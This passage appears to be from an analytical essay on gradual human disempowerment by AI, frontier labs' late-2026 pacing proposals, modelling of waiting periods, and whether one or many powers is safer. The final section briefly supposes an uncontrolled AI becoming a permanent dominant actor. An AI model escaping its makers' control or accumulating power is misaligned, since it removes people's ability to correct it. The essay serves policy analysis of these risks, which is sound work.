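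AI would weaken several checks that citizens have on the state at once. Kulveit and colleagues point out that states funded by oil instead of taxes can more easily ignore their citizens, and a state funded by taxes on AI companies might do the same. With automated police, it would also have little to fear from protests or mutiny. Elections could continue but come to matter little as ministers relied on AI to advise them, draft laws and carry them out.

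Having many comparable actors makes it harder for any of them to keep people in charge. A company that keeps people in charge of its decisions loses business to one that lets AI decide faster, and a state that insists on human officers and administrators falls behind neighbours that don't. People may also stop training for jobs that they expect AI to take, which makes replacing them even more attractive. A single dominant government could keep people in charge even if this made it less effective, but a government with rivals would lose ground to them by doing so.

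The decline could be pleasant for a long time. Under what the paper calls relative disempowerment, people grow richer while their share of wealth and power shrinks, as in the example where they became 1,350 times richer and owned 16 percent of the economy. In the absolute form, AI businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and some necessities become unaffordable. People would get little warning from their wages. In one of the paper's models, based on work by the economist Anton Korinek, wages rise at first and then collapse before AI has automated every task. Hanson had found the same pattern in an early paper on growth with machine workers. Wages rise while machines make people more productive, then fall once machines begin to replace them.

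Kulveit and colleagues argue that the parts of society might not correct one another, because influence runs in every direction. Voters could tell the state to tax AI companies and share the money out, but the companies could also use their money to influence voters and the state. The tobacco industry did this for decades to shape both the law and public opinion, and AI companies would have far more money. Sharing out the proceeds would also make citizens dependent on the state just as the state stopped depending on them.

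Another reply is that people with obedient AIs could ask them for help. An AI adviser could warn its owner that a law was about to weaken voters, or help a million people organise against it. This is probably the best hope, and it seems underrated. But a warning is not enough if the owner would lose out by acting on it. If an AI tells a manager that replacing the staff will slightly weaken human influence, the manager may well replace them anyway, because competitors are going to.

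*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the premise, which the paper shares with other gradual scenarios, that AI progress continues without interruption. Wars, shortages or political revolts could interrupt it, and a ten-year break would give institutions time to adapt. The criticism is fair, but the mechanism only needs AI to become cheaper than people at most work. The pressure would remain even if progress then stopped.

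The weakest part of the case is the inference that humans who lose influence would also fail to survive, because even a small, ignored minority can take few resources to keep alive. But Kulveit and colleagues are right that owning property wouldn't be enough to protect humans, since property rights depend on a state to enforce them. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process, and suggest first measuring it by tracking AI's share of national income and the fraction of major company decisions that AI makes.

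### How near-equal rivals behaved in late 2026

The leading American laboratories are close enough that none can count on winning, so their conduct is a small test of what comparable actors do. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, then at or near the front, called for slower improvement in *We Must Pace the Frontier* so that safety work could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, outlines a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories. The law would also let the government block risky training and make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

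Anthropic took some steps alone. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that it delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and the model's alignment. It also promised a 14-day waiting period. Amodei wants 60 to 90 days for everyone, and the difference may partly reflect how long a company thinks it can wait while its rivals are free to continue.

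On the same day as Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how smart AI becomes relative to people, and to raise the limits as developers demonstrate adequate safeguards. They also praise competition for helping to prevent a concentration of power. In a commentary with the same title, Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

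Any common limit needs a measure, and OpenAI's chief scientist had suggested one a week earlier. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed measuring how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. A perplexity of 8 means the model is on average as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options, so a lower perplexity is better. Researchers often use its logarithm, called the loss. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures and admitted they would show competitors where the company stood.

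Anthropic replied on 4 December by publishing its own curve. But *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It misses much of what makes a model capable, because it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve problems. Developers could easily game it. And a limit on loss would push them to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which the limit doesn't cover. Two companies could then have the same permitted loss while one had far more capable models. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has suggested publishing other figures, including AI's share of AI research and how a company divides its computing power.

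The rivals were less open about their methods. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. That may well be true, but a company guarding its lead would also redact such evidence.

Amodei calls his strategy a "Race to the Top", in which companies copy one another's good practices. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic, and finds that those companies then take more interest in the reasons the recruits gave. He concedes that the strategy works best for a leading company, and that its lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is therefore running two races, one towards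 better practices and one towards superintelligence, and drawing others into both.

This evidence fits Hanson's view better than the expectation that near-equal rivals will hide everything and fight. The rivals shared some embarrassing numbers and asked for rules that would bind themselves. But most of this is still talk, and they have sacrificed little so far.

### What pacing would do to the gap

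Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, modeled how the proposed wait would affect an AI takeoff. They found that a 60-day wait before each new model joined the research would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI) by about four months, and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. The delays are short because research continues during the wait with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain a year or two.

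Four months is still long compared with the gaps between rivals. Another leading laboratory is probably about one month behind the leader, and the best Chinese developer about six. If the model is right and only the leader waited 60 days, its nearest rival could overtake it, and the Chinese developer might end up only two months behind. Even the 14-day wait would set the leader back about a month, roughly its lead over its nearest rival.

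If everyone waited, the order would stay the same and the lag in months would hardly change, but each month of lag would matter less. For example, if the waits lengthened the time ability takes to double from two months to three, a laboratory one month behind would have 79 percent of the leader's ability instead of 71 percent.

| Measure | If every developer complies | If only the leader complies |
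|---|---|---|
| Wait before using a new model for research | Same lag in months, smaller gap in ability | Nearest rivals catch up or overtake |
| Limit on ability, lifted at a fixed date | Followers catch up at the limit | Followers pass the leader |
| Limit on ability, lifted for each company that shows adequate safeguards | The leader may go first and keep its lead | Followers pass the leader |
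| Limit on loss alone | Gap moves to reinforcement learning | Same, with some help to followers |
| Published measurements | Gap easier to see | Rivals learn where the leader stands |

Anthropic's promise, which Häggström (2026) quotes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, applies to "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities". A rule worded this way would slow the leader and leave followers free to catch up. If the leader sold access to a new model during its waiting period, a rival could also use it for AI research before the leader did, unless the rule covered customers too.

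China would not have to obey an American law. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making superintelligence safe needs many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is long enough for reasonable precautions and that there are other ways to hold China back. Amodei wants to keep export controls on chips, so his plan would slow both the leaders and the followers. An American slowdown would also slow Chinese developers somewhat, since they learn so much from American models.

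When Anthropic calls for regulation, critics accuse it of "regulatory capture", as Amodei acknowledged in September. They mean that an established company is asking for rules that would protect it from competitors. The charge fits some parts of Amodei's November plan better than others. Audits and resident evaluators cost a small company a larger share of its budget, and a government that can block training might be gentler with a company it knows well. But a wait that applies only at the frontier works against the leaders, because it delays only them. Amodei also says that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that obeying the new law should not protect a company from being sued. A company that only wanted protection would probably ask for the opposite. The charge would look much stronger if the final law exempted the current leaders from something, or made newcomers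 prove more than the leaders had to.

### One dominant actor or many

A single dominant actor is dangerous because everything depends on its aims and competence, and nobody can correct it afterwards. If it is an AI that its makers failed to control, or a small group that answers to no one, the mistake could be permanent. Many actors can correct mistakes, but they also make more of them, and competition gives each one reasons to be careless, to arm itself and to replace people.

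The safety of such a transition depends largely on whether the other actors can contain one actor's mistake. Suppose that ten powers each have an independent 1 percent chance per year of causing a disaster that would ruin the world if nobody stopped it. Over ten years, the chance of at least one such disaster is about 63 percent. If the other powers can stop 90 percent of them, the chance that at least one gets through is under 10 percent. A single ruler with a 30 percent chance of turning out badly would therefore be safer than ten powers that can't stop each other's disasters, but much more dangerous than ten that can stop 90 percent of them.

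| Fact about the world | Favours many actors | Favours one, or one binding set of rules |
|---|---|---|
| Attack and defence | Defenders can contain an attack or accident | One careless actor can ruin everyone |
| Controlling AI | Ordinary care is enough | Only a slow, very careful project can manage it |
| Agreements | Rivals can check that others are complying | Cheating is easy to hide |
| Copying and automation | Laws can limit both without the loss of much power | Any state that limits them falls behind |
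| The likely leader | Secretive, or accountable to few people | Accountable, and willing to give up power |

The third row matters most in practice, because rivals who can verify a treaty could follow common rules without being ruled by a single power. AI might help with verification, and the hotline that the United States and China have set up for reporting AI incidents is a small beginning. The last row is a problem for anyone who would welcome a singleton, because the fastest project wins a breakout, and the project willing to take the fewest precautions has an advantage.
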